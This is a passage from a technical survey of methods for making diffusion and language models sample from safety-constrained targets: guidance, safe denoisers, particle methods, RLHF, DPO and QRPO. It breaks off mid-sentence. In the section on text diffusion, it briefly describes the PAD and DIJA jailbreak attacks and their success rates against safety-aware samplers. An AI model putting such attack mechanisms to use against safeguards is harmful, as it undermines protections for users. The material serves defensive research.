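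Computing V(y) exactly would require denoising y in every possible way and scoring all the results. According to *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors* (Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), training-free methods typically evaluate the reward at the denoised estimate D(y) instead, which biases the samples. These methods apply the factor to the average of the possible pictures rather than averaging the factor over them. If y could have come from either of two acceptable pictures, D(y) is a blend of the two, and a classifier might reject the blend even though V(y) is 1. Two unsafe pictures might also blend into something the classifier accepts. With a hard filter, φ(D(y)) is also flat except at the boundary between 0 and 1, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide the sampling.

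### A Gaussian example

Suppose the base model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and the safety factor has the same shape, φ(x) = exp(−x²/2). The target is the product of two N(0,1) densities, or "experts", which has variance 1/2. Adding noise of variance 1 raises the target's variance to 1.5.

When a sampler adds the scores of two diffusion models, such as a general image model and one trained only on safe images, it uses the product of their noisy distributions. Multiplying the original distributions and then adding noise generally gives a different result. For example, adding noise of variance 1 to two Gaussians of variance 1 gives each a variance of 2, so their product has variance 1. Multiplying the Gaussians first and then adding the same noise gives variance 1.5. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*,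 point out that following the summed scores doesn't sample from the product of the original distributions except in special cases.

At noise level 1 the base model's score is −y/2, and the methods differ in what they add to it. The last two columns of the table give the variance of the finished samples, computed by solving the samplers' equations with very small steps, starting from noise of standard deviation 10.

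| Guidance | Added term at noise level 1 | Variance this implies at noise level 1 | Final variance, fresh noise added | Final variance, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −y/6 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Factor at the denoised estimate | −y/4 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Score of the second noisy expert | −y/2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Most of the damage from adding scores happens early. At noise level 10, y contains almost no information about x, so V(y) is nearly flat and the exact term is tiny, while the second expert's score is about 200 times as large. The deterministic sampler therefore pulls samples towards zero before any detail has formed and removes nearly all their variety.

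Once the noise is gone, the product of the noisy experts has the right variance, 1/2. But at noise level 2 its variance is 2.5, which is less than the noise's own variance of 4, so the product can't be the noisy version of any distribution. A sampler that follows the product's scores therefore can't be expected to match the product at every noise level, and the two kinds of sampler produce different final distributions.

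### Classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image models commonly use classifier-free guidance (CFG) to make pictures follow a prompt more closely. The model learns two denoisers, D(y | c) for pictures with description c, and D(y) for pictures in general. CFG combines them with a weight w:

w · D(y | c) + (1 − w) · D(y)

When w = 1, the sampler uses only the conditional denoiser and is exact apart from training and step-size errors. The safety factor is then φ(x) = P(c | x), the probability that picture x has description c. By Bayes' rule, the conditional score differs from the ordinary score by ∇ log V(y), where V(y) is the average of P(c | x) over the clean pictures x that could have produced the noisy picture y. The conditional denoiser learns the effect of this averaging from training on noisy pictures with their descriptions. If c is the label "safe", the sampler draws from the base model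 conditioned on that label.

Users usually set w above 1, and the intended target is then p₀(x) P(c | x)ʷ, rescaled. Sampling from this target requires the average of P(c | x)ʷ over the clean pictures that could have produced y, but CFG uses the wth power of the average of P(c | x). If half of those pictures certainly match the description and the rest certainly don't, the correct value for w = 2 is 0.5, but CFG uses 0.25.

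If a label is hard, meaning P(c | x) is always 0 or 1, raising that probability to a power changes nothing, so the target is the same for every w. With exact denoisers, w = 1 already samples from this target, and a larger weight only adds distortion. Users still have a good reason to raise w, because real denoisers are imperfect and moderate guidance often improves their pictures, but raising it doesn't enforce the same constraint more strictly.

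Moufad and colleagues give a Gaussian example in which the condition is an imprecise measurement of x. With w = 2, noise level 1 and a measurement error of variance 1, the density that CFG follows has variance 1.2, while the noisy target has variance 1.33. They prove that no distribution of clean data, with noise added, matches CFG's densities at every noise level.

They also identify the missing term:

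exact score = CFG score + (w − 1) ∇R(y)

R(y) is the Rényi divergence of order w from the distribution of clean pictures given y to the distribution given both y and the description. The extra term pushes samples towards places where the description still makes a large difference, which keeps them from crowding together. In a one-dimensional test, CFG's samples collapsed onto a single peak and missed other regions with substantial probability under the target.

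The missing term shrinks in proportion to σ² as the noise disappears, and Moufad and colleagues use this to reduce the error. They generate a picture with little or no guidance, add a small amount of noise, remove it with strong guidance, and repeat. Strong guidance therefore acts only at noise levels where its error is small. The method clearly improved on CFG for ImageNet pictures and audio, but it is still approximate because the added noise isn't infinitesimal.

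Researchers only partly understand what CFG samples. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of the region a class occupies, that it behaves like alternating steps of denoising and sharpening, and that for mixtures of Gaussians it makes samples easier to classify but less diverse. In the paper's own illustration, the sampler keeps some probability on a peak that the target removes, so the distribution CFG samples isn't always just a more extreme version of the target.

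Metzer and colleagues also compare, at each noise level, the gain in alignment with the prompt, measured by the model's own implicit classifier, with the KL divergence from the w = 1 distribution. The density whose score CFG follows gives the largest possible gain for its KL divergence. Each further unit of alignment adds w − 1 nats of divergence, or four nats at w = 5. The CFG sampler doesn't reach this optimum on widely used image models, and some other guidance methods come closer.

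The normalising constant can be measured in this setting. Metzer and colleagues prove that log Z at a given noise level is w − 1 times a Rényi divergence, which they estimate from the squared differences between the two denoisers. The estimate helps in choosing w, but estimating the differences correctly requires separate sampling at each noise level.

### The safe denoiser

A sampler can also steer away from unsafe images by subtracting a multiple of the direction towards them. Mingyu Kim, Dongjun Kim and colleagues derived the exact multiple for image models in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (2025). Yusuf, Jiang and Park restate the result and adapt it to text in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026).

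Let u be the probability that the clean output behind y is unsafe. The ordinary denoiser averages over safe and unsafe outputs:

D(y) = (1 − u) · D_safe(y) + u · D_unsafe(y)

Solving for the safe part gives the safe denoiser:

D_safe(y) = D(y) + (u / (1 − u)) · (D(y) − D_unsafe(y))

The multiple is the odds that the output is unsafe. By Bayes' rule,

u / (1 − u) = (Z_unsafe / Z_safe) · p_unsafe(y) / p_safe(y)

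where p_unsafe and p_safe are the densities of noisy unsafe and noisy safe outputs. Z_safe is the Z of the hard constraint, and Z_unsafe is 1 − Z. Since 1 − u is V(y), the multiple also equals (1 − V)/V. An exact safe denoiser would sample from the hard-constraint target, but it needs the same lookahead value as every other exact method.

The unsafe terms are fairly easy to estimate from a set of unsafe examples. D_unsafe(y) is their average, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced y, and p_unsafe(y) is the average of those likelihoods. The safe density would require a pass over nearly all the training data at every step. Both versions of the method therefore replace everything except p_unsafe(y) with a constant η, which the user tunes:

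multiple ≈ η · p_unsafe(y)

This can change the multiple greatly. Suppose the base model produces a safe output, x = 1, 90% of the time and an unsafe one, x = −1, 10% of the time. Suppose also that the noise level is 1 and that η has the value that makes the multiple correct at y = 0.

| y | Exact multiple | Approximate multiple | Exact safe estimate | Approximate safe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
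| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.30 |
| −3 | 44.8 | 0.025 | 1 | −0.96 |

At y = −3 the output is almost certainly unsafe, so the exact correction is strongest there. But the approximate correction is weakest there, because y is also far from the unsafe example and p_unsafe(y) is small. Raising η enough to fix this would make the multiple about 200 at y = 0 and push the estimate to about 360, far outside the range of real outputs.

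A fixed η also can't adapt to the prompt. If a hostile prompt makes 99.9% of the base model's outputs unsafe, Z_unsafe/Z_safe rises from 1/9 to 999, and the exact multiple becomes about 9,000 times as large at every y. Yusuf and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the data is unsafe and recommend retraining when the fraction is larger.

Researchers working on images found that this kind of guidance has to be strong at the start and fade later, or it damages the pictures. The user therefore has to choose a time window as well as η. Newer image models leave less room for such adjustments because they generate a picture in only a few steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) applies a similar Bayesian decomposition to the velocity, the direction in which these models move a picture at each step. The method steers towards safe pictures without changing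 the prompt. Choi and Yoon observed that it left pictures from harmless prompts unchanged, so they added a risk score to identify such prompts and skip the correction, which saves computation.

### Safe denoisers for text

Some language models also use diffusion. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden. At each step it predicts a probability distribution for every hidden position, reveals some tokens, and predicts the rest again. The predicted probabilities are the denoiser, and the masks act as the noise.

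The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) of Yusuf and colleagues lowers the probability of tokens that would make the text resemble a collection of unsafe examples. Safety hardly improves beyond 500 to 1,000 examples. Under the exact formula, one revealed token that differs from an example rules that example out, so after a few steps no examples would be left. SAD therefore gives mismatches a small positive weight, which is another departure from that formula.

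On prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, SAD modestly reduced the share of unsafe outputs, from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA, which has eight billion parameters. MDLM's answers to harmless prompts were about as close to reference texts as before. SAD took about 1/29 as long as a method that uses eight particles and matched its unsafe rate.

SAD's effect on jailbreaks depended heavily on the attack. For the chat version of LLaDA, it cut the success rate of PAD, an attack that plants compliant phrases at several points in the answer, from 45.6% to 29.6%. Against DIJA, which writes harmful text around blanks for the model to fill, it cut the rate only from 59.5% to 57.4%. On jailbreak prompts without either technique, the success rate fell only from 4.6% to 4.2%, but refusals fell from 87.4% to 6.6%. SAD apparently replaced most of the refusals with answers that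 the automatic judge rated harmless. These figures are for the best settings tried, and Yusuf and colleagues warn that style may affect automatic judges' ratings and that SAD is "not a safety certificate".

In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (October 2026) present SADDER, a successor to SAD. SADDER compares the model's internal activations at each position with average activations for harmful and for safe responses, and applies the correction only if they are closer to the harmful average. Yusuf and colleagues prove that the correction is exact for a position if its strength equals the odds that the position is unsafe, but neither SAD nor SADDER computes these odds, so neither comes with a guarantee.

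The table shows results for the base version of LLaDA on 600 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails. The perplexity column is for harmless prompts, with the settings chosen for RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Unsafe, RealToxicityPrompts | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity | Model evaluations per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.6% | 38.6% | 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 27.1% | 30.0 | 32 |
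| SADDER | 29.4% | 29.9% | 18.4 | 32 |
| Eight particles | 20.6% | 28.2% | 18.2 | 256 |
| Best of eight texts | 19.0% | 18.6% | 19.5 | 256 |

SADDER's clearest advantage over SAD is that it damages harmless text much less. Which of the two is safer depends on the prompts and the model. On Dream, another masked model, SAD had the lower unsafe rate on both collections. Neither did much against the DIJA attack, which succeeded on Dream's chat version 82.0% of the time without guidance, 85.3% with SAD and 77.7% with SADDER.

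Drawing eight texts and keeping the best one was the safest method in the table, but it took eight times the compute and still left about 19% of texts unsafe. If every prompt had the same 38.6% risk and the selection were perfect, the kept text would be unsafe only when all eight were, which would happen 0.05% of the time. So either some prompts nearly always lead to unsafe text, meaning Z is very small for them, or the reward used to pick the best text is often wrong.

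A variant that applies SAD everywhere in the early steps reduced Dream's refusals of safe requests by 35 percentage points, but raised the share of harmful answers to similar but unsafe requests from 0% to 6.9%. Steering away from unsafe examples can thus also steer away from refusals, which matters if refusing was the safest available response.

### Correcting guidance with particles

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct guidance as it corrects masking, with noisy pictures as the particles instead of partial texts. Skreta and colleagues derive the weights that make this work for sums of scores, and call them Feynman-Kac correctors. For CFG, the logarithm of a particle's weight grows at the rate

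½ g² · w(w − 1) · ‖∇ log p(y | c) − ∇ log p(y)‖²

where g sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. The rate is zero at w = 1, where CFG needs no correction. For larger w, particles gain weight wherever the two scores disagree. The sampler has already computed both scores, so the weights themselves take almost no extra computation, and the added cost comes from running several particles.

In the Gaussian example, the correct weight grows in proportion to y², so particles far from zero get more copies, which offsets the excessive pull towards the centre. The weighted particles follow the product of the noisy experts at each step, with variance 1 at noise level 1, and end at the correct variance of 1/2. Before the final step, they don't have to match the noisy version of the target.

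The correctors are exact only with exact scores, small steps and unlimited particles. Images have so many dimensions that the particles' weights quickly become uneven, and GPU memory limits the number of particles. Kalaivanan and colleagues tested the correctors with 256 particles on a 256-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a known answer. Without resampling, one to three particles ended up with nearly all the weight.

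| Method | Resampling | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman-Kac correctors | Never | 7.6 |
| Feynman-Kac correctors | When weights are uneven | 4.5 |
| Feynman-Kac correctors | Every step | 3.7 |
| Interacting particle guidance | Not needed | 0.84 |

Their own method, interacting particle guidance, moves particles instead of reweighting them. At each step, it solves a system of equations, with one unknown per particle, to find an extra velocity that cancels the changes in weight as nearly as possible. For a few hundred particles, this takes negligible time compared with running the diffusion model. But it needs the gradient of the reward, so it can't use a hard filter directly.

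Adding particles can't remove every error. Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, published in July, split the total error into two parts:

- The particle error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M particles, so halving it takes four times as many.
- The approximation bias comes from the starting noise, the learned score, the step size and the approximate guidance functions, and doesn't depend on M.

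They also show that, under certain conditions on the learned score and the guidance, later steps dampen earlier errors. Their target is the true data distribution multiplied by the factor, so part of the bias is error the diffusion model would make without guidance. Poor guidance functions can add to this bias. In left-to-right text generation, by contrast, the base model's probabilities are known exactly, and a poor lookahead estimate only slows convergence.

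### Constraints on masked text diffusion

A sampler for masked text models can enforce some constraints exactly at each step and still get the overall distribution wrong. At each step, the model predicts the hidden tokens independently of each other. If a finite automaton can check the constraint, dynamic programming can sum over all acceptable ways to fill the blanks, and the sampler can draw a complete acceptable text. The sampler then keeps only some of these tokens, and the model predicts the rest again.

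*Twist, Don't Tilt* shows how this goes wrong with a text of three tokens, each a or b. Any a's must come first, and at least one b must follow. The third token is already b, the sampler will reveal the second token next, and the model currently gives a and b equal probability in each of the first two positions.

If the second token is a, the first must also be a, which has probability 0.5. If the second token is b, the first can be either. The sampler therefore chooses a for the second position with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. But once that a is in place, the model raises the probability of another a in the first position to 0.9. The chance of an acceptable sequence was therefore 0.9, so the correct probability of choosing a was 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 9/19, or 47%.

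Each step was exact for the model's predictions at that point, but those predictions changed. The bias disappears if the model reveals everything in one step, or if its revisions change the chances equally along every path.

The correction, TWISTER, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo. It weights each particle by the new chance of an acceptable ending divided by the old chance. In the example, the weight after choosing a is 0.9/0.5 = 9/5, which turns the odds of 1 to 2 into the correct 9 to 10. The dynamic programming that draws the tokens also computes both chances.

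On 94 tasks that required JSON in a given format, the base version of Dream took an average of 22 seconds per output with the uncorrected sampler, 32 seconds with one-particle TWISTER and 42 seconds with four-particle TWISTER. The ten seconds added by one-particle TWISTER bring no correction, because a particle's weight affects the output only when there are other particles to choose from. All three samplers produced the required format 98% of the time, because the correction changes only how often each acceptable output appears. Like masking, TWISTER could handle a list of banned words but not a safety classifier for complete texts.

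## Training the product into the model with RLHF and related methods

Training can build the safety factor into the model's weights, so the model generates text at its normal speed. The most common approach is RLHF with a KL penalty, whose optimum is, in theory, exactly the target distribution.

### Why training never needs Z

Let q be the model in training. RLHF maximises the average reward of q's outputs, minus β times the KL divergence from q to the base model:

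J(q) = (average of r(x) over outputs of q) − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

With φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β), the target is π(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log( π(x) / p₀(x) ) + β log Z

Now put this into J. The KL term is the average of β log(q(x)/p₀(x)), so p₀ cancels and leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π)

The first term is the same for every q, so maximising J minimises the divergence from q to the target. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q = π. Z only shifts J by a constant, so training can ignore it. The algorithm draws outputs from q, scores each one by r(x) − β log(q(x)/p₀(x)), and makes outputs with above-average scores more likely.

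Suppose the base model is unsafe 10% of the time, safe outputs have reward 0, unsafe ones have reward −1, and β = 0.5. Then Z is 0.914, and three possible models compare as follows:

| Model | Unsafe outputs | KL from the base model | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0 | −0.100 |
| Never unsafe | 0% | 0.105 | −0.053 |
| Target | 1.5% | 0.061 | −0.045 |

Perfect training would leave 1.5% of outputs unsafe, because removing the rest would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. A smaller β would leave fewer unsafe outputs because it weakens the penalty.

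Repeating the training also has the same effect as lowering β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that if each round uses the same reward and takes the previous round's optimum as its base model, N rounds have the same final target as one round with β/N. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.02, and this target can be much further from the original model than the target of a single round at β = 0.1.

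### The Bayesian reading and its limits

Since KL(q ‖ π) is never negative, J/β is a lower bound on log Z. Variational inference, a standard technique, fits a model to a Bayesian posterior by raising such a bound, and Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF with a KL penalty does the same. On their account, the KL penalty explains why RLHF works. Without it, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. Generative Distributional Control also minimises a divergence to a target, but it does not use reinforcement learning, and it gets comparable results.

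One objection is that users sometimes want a single best output, as in translation. Korbak and colleagues see some merit in this, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most likely output is often poor.

A more serious objection is that the identity describes the optimum, but real training may stop far from it. The Bayesian reading then explains what the objective rewards but not what the trained model does. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account also doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model throughout training. Matrenok and colleagues found that two versions of a reward with nearly the same theoretical optimum can lead to models that perform differently, because training doesn't reach the optimum.

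### Dropping outputs is cheap

The direction of the divergence matters only if training stops early or no setting of the weights reproduces π. If training reached π, the divergence would be zero in both directions.

KL(q ‖ π) is a sum of terms q(x) log(q(x)/π(x)). *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for training diffusion models, points out that an output's term is zero when q never produces it, however common it is under the target π. In the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ q), the term π(x) log(π(x)/q(x)) goes to infinity as q(x) goes to zero. The table compares the two directions for a target that excludes unsafe outputs completely.

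| Error in the trained model | KL(q ‖ π), as in RLHF | KL(π ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Drops 1% of the target | 0.01 | infinite |
| Drops half of the target | 0.69 | infinite |
| Produces unsafe outputs 10% of the time | infinite | 0.105 |

RLHF's direction is therefore stricter about unsafe outputs than the opposite direction, but it preserves less variety.

A model that can't represent the target has to make one of these errors. Suppose the target produces 00 and 11 with equal probability and never 01 or 10, but the model has to choose each bit independently. Minimising KL(q ‖ π) gives a model that always writes 00 or always writes 11. Minimising KL(π ‖ q) gives two fair coin flips, so half of the outputs are forbidden. Real language models are less limited because they can take earlier tokens into account, but Kim and colleagues' logic puzzles show that no efficient left-to-right model can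 represent some targets.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. The natural target is the filtered base model, π, but RLHF can't be used to train toward it directly, because every language model q gives invalid outputs some probability, which makes KL(q ‖ π) infinite. With a finite β, the target is softer and keeps some invalid outputs. If β = 0.1 and only one in a thousand of the base model's outputs is valid, 4.3% of the target's outputs are still invalid.

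According to the paper, when the model can't match the target, such rewards reduce variety because of the direction of the divergence that RLHF minimises. The paper suggests that the opposite direction could avoid this, and describes earlier experiments in which moving towards it increased variety with some loss of precision.

Reversing the KL penalty is a separate change, and it alters the target itself. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the optimum under the usual penalty, KL(q ‖ p₀), with the optimum under KL(p₀ ‖ q). The second is

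q(x) = β p₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where λ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's probability now falls only in inverse proportion to its shortfall in reward, instead of exponentially. With 10% unsafe outputs, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the usual optimum is unsafe about five times in a million, and this one 0.9% of the time.

The reversed penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy can take nearly all the probability if its reward is high enough relative to β. If the base model uses the best strategy 10% of the time, every other strategy's reward is at least 1 lower, and β = 0.01, the optimal model uses the best strategy at least 99.1% of the time.

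### Training in the opposite direction

To minimise KL(π ‖ q), one raises the average of log q(x) over outputs of the target. Since the target is hard to sample, distributional policy gradients, which Khalifa and colleagues used for their biographies, draw outputs from the current model and weight each one by

p₀(x) φ(x) / ( Z · q(x) )

With a single prompt, leaving out Z only changes the size of the training steps. An estimate of Z is still useful because the weights average to Z when they aren't divided by it, and subtracting that average makes the updates less noisy. Measuring KL(π ‖ q) also requires an estimate of Z.

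When a model is trained on many prompts, leaving out the normalising constant Z multiplies each prompt's influence by its own Z, so a hostile prompt with Z = 0.001 has 1/900 of the influence of an ordinary prompt with Z = 0.9. If the model can't fit every prompt, it will fit the hostile ones worst.

A simple version of the method is to draw outputs from the base model, discard those that fail a filter, and fine-tune on the rest. Keeping the same number of passing outputs for every prompt has the same effect as dividing by Z. The rejected outputs have zero weight, so their probability falls only as the probability of other outputs rises.

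Estimating Z from the same samples can also go wrong. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) rescaled the weights of each batch to sum to one. When all the samples for a prompt were the same text, that text received the full weight, however poor it was, and training made it even more likely. Contrastive twist learning, a method from the work on sequential Monte Carlo for learning lookahead values, avoids this because it has a second term that cancels the update when all the samples are the same.

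*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes KL(π ‖ q) as the ideal objective, but intractable for a method that samples only from the model being trained. It instead samples a group of outputs for each prompt, uses their rewards to form a small target distribution over the group, and trains the model to match it, alongside an ordinary reward objective. Z becomes a sum over the group. This may slow the loss of variety, but an output the model no longer produces can't appear in a group, so the method probably can't bring it back.

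*TMPO* uses a similar group target. It guarantees that if the KL divergence from the group's target to the model is at most δ, each member's probability under the model differs from its target by at most √(δ/2). With δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.1, which is weak for rare outputs.

### How DPO cancels Z

DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the model in training. It starts from the same expression for the reward. For a preferred answer x and a rejected answer y, the term β log Z is the same and drops out of the difference:

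r(x) − r(y) = β log( π(x) / p₀(x) ) − β log( π(y) / p₀(y) )

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer x to y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))). It replaces π with q and adjusts q to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

The cancellation has a cost, because the loss now depends only on the ratio q(x)/q(y). Halving both probabilities doesn't change it. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contain a single comparison, in which B beats A. Suppose the loss is lowest when B is twice as likely as A. Both of these models achieve it:

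| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Possible result | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Another possible result | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the preferred answer has become less likely and the probability of the unseen answer C has more than doubled. If C is harmful, training has made the model more dangerous while fitting the data perfectly. If the data compared all possible outputs with each other, the ratios and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine the whole distribution, but real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs.

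DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for much of the drop. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10.

Their remedy is a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two answers near its original value:

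λ · ( log [ (q(x) + q(y)) / (p₀(x) + p₀(y)) ] )²

They report relative gains of over 20% on a test of chat answers and over 9% on general benchmarks. The penalty rules out the last row of the table, but it doesn't supply the missing Z. If both answers in a pair are harmful, the target lowers their total probability, while the penalty works against that decrease.

The practical version also replaces each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the raw probabilities of long texts are tiny and vary enormously. These means don't sum to one over all outputs, so keeping their total constant doesn't keep the actual total probability constant. For a text of 100 tokens, a 1% rise in the mean multiplies the text's probability by 2.7.

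### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF optimum itself gives the preferred answer the higher probability. This requires

log( p₀(x) / p₀(y) ) > −( r(x) − r(y) ) / β

Suppose the preferred answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's, and β = 0.1. The target then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. If the rejected answer is 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one under the base model, it is still almost 7 times as likely under the target. DPO's loss would fall even if training only reduced that ratio from 1,000 to 500, so a falling loss doesn't show that the preferred answer has become the more likely one.

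This is a useful warning, but the claim that the two methods then pursue different objectives seems too strong, because Z cancels whether or not the condition holds. With enough data from the Bradley–Terry model, and a model able to fit it, DPO's loss is lowest at the same ratio as under π, whichever answer that ratio favours. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF's optimum also prefers the worse answer in such cases. The problem is therefore in the target, which combines the reward with whatever the base model already preferred. Their method changes the target by adding constraints in favour of the preferred answer.

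Comparing two particular texts is also a harsh test, because a longer answer usually has a far lower probability than a short one, even if the model nearly always gives answers of the longer kind. Safety depends on the total probability of each kind of answer.

The methods can differ when data is limited. If each pair has only one recorded preference, DPO's loss keeps falling as q(x)/q(y) grows without limit, although the target ratio is finite. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this led models to give even preferred answers almost no probability.

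### Estimating Z for each prompt

Some methods train on single answers with numerical rewards. They have no second answer with which to cancel Z, so they fit the equation directly, by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of

β log( q(x) / p₀(x) ) = r(x) − β log Z

This method specifies each answer's probability rather than only a ratio, which removes the ambiguity in DPO for the answers in the data. But an error in the estimate of Z now affects every answer to the prompt. If the estimate is ten times too low, the target probabilities are ten times too high.

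The obvious way to estimate the normalising constant is to average φ over a few outputs from the base model. If 1% of answers are acceptable under a hard constraint, then 92% of the time eight samples will contain no acceptable answer, so the estimate is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 12.5%, which is more than twelve times too high.

Soft rewards can make Z even harder to estimate. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonably accurate estimate of Z takes about 10⁴⁰ samples, because most of Z comes from outputs about ten standard deviations above the average reward, which no realistic sample contains.

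Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, use only the answers y₁, y₂ and so on that the dataset already has for the prompt:

Ẑ = p₀(y₁) exp(r(y₁)/β) + p₀(y₂) exp(r(y₂)/β) + …

Ẑ sums over only a handful of the outputs that Z sums over. For long answers it's far too small, since even a good answer of 100 tokens may have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Dividing by Ẑ makes the target probabilities of the observed answers sum to exactly one, so a model that fit them perfectly would produce only those answers. Faye and colleagues report that their method produced better and less toxic text than several competing methods. That may well be true, but this formula can't be the reason unless training stops long before the fit is good.

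An earlier method, Direct Reward Optimization, trains a second network to predict β log Z from the prompt. Faye and colleagues describe the joint training as unstable. The method can also leave q undetermined, because if a prompt has only one answer in the data, the second network can make the two sides equal for any q, unless what it learned from other prompts prevents this.

### Replacing rewards by quantiles

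Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by changing the reward so that Z is known in advance. They note that Z depends only on how the rewards of the base model's outputs are distributed, because it is the average of exp(r/β) over them. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) therefore replaces the reward of an output x by its quantile:

u(x) = the share of the base model's outputs whose reward is at most r(x)

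An output better than 80% of the others has u = 0.8. If ties are rare, 10% of outputs have u below 0.1, 20% have u below 0.2, and so on, so u is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The average of exp(u/β) is then an integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. QRPO uses this value in the squared-error loss, so it only has to estimate u, which it does by comparing each training answer's reward with the rewards of 1 to 20 outputs from the base model. These estimates are noisy, but they enter the loss linearly, so their errors tend to cancel out over many prompts. Errors in an estimated log Z would not cancel out, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average.

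The drawback is that this changes the target. With β = 0.1, the best output becomes ten times as likely as under the base model, the median output becomes about 1/15 as likely, and only the top 23% of outputs gain probability. Matrenok and colleagues show that the target is close to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here. Since no quantile exceeds 1, heavy-tailed errors in the reward can't dominate the target.

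The same bound makes the method less effective on hostile prompts. The table shows the unsafe share of the target at β = 0.1 for two rewards. The first is 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones. The second is the quantile of a continuous reward that always ranks safe outputs above unsafe ones.

| Base model unsafe | Target with 0/1 reward | Target with quantile reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0005% | 0.008% |
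| 50% | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.04% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 4.3% | 99% |

If one output in a thousand is safe, multiplying the probability of safe outputs by ten raises it to one in a hundred. Quantiles also discard how much outputs differ, so an output that is slightly worse than the rest and one that is catastrophic get nearly the same quantile if both are near the bottom.

The formula for Z doesn't hold when the reward takes only a few values, as a safe-or-unsafe label does. In that case, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the probability of each value by counting, which brings back the difficulty with rare acceptable answers.

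The researchers trained 225 models with each of four methods. On programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. On chat, QRPO was usually among the best methods, and its advantage was clearer with a Llama model than with a Mistral model. These experiments measured quality, not safety or distance from the target.

The best chat results came from very small values of β, such as 0.0003, where only the top 0.24% of the base model's outputs should gain probability. Training then mostly lowers the probability of the answers in the training data, and where that probability goes depends on how the network generalises. Matrenok and colleagues saw rapid improvement followed by sharp degradation in this regime, and consider it unsuitable for training a general-purpose model. Probability can therefore still move to unseen outputs, as in DPO,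 even when Z is known exactly.

### Unsafe outputs that training rarely samples

RLHF updates the model using outputs it produces during training, so as unsafe outputs become rarer, fewer updates act on them directly. If one in a million outputs is unsafe, a run of 500,000 samples has a 61% chance of containing none.

In a model with a single adjustable number, the log-odds of an unsafe output, training slows as unsafe outputs become rarer. The gradient of the average reward is roughly proportional to the probability of an unsafe output, so with plain gradient steps at a fixed learning rate, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as going from 10% to 1%. Large networks can generalise from one unsafe output to similar ones, which should help but isn't guaranteed to.

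The training method of Zhao and colleagues, RePULSe, uses a second language model to find these outputs. This proposal model approximates the distribution

q(x) exp(−b · r(x)), rescaled to sum to one

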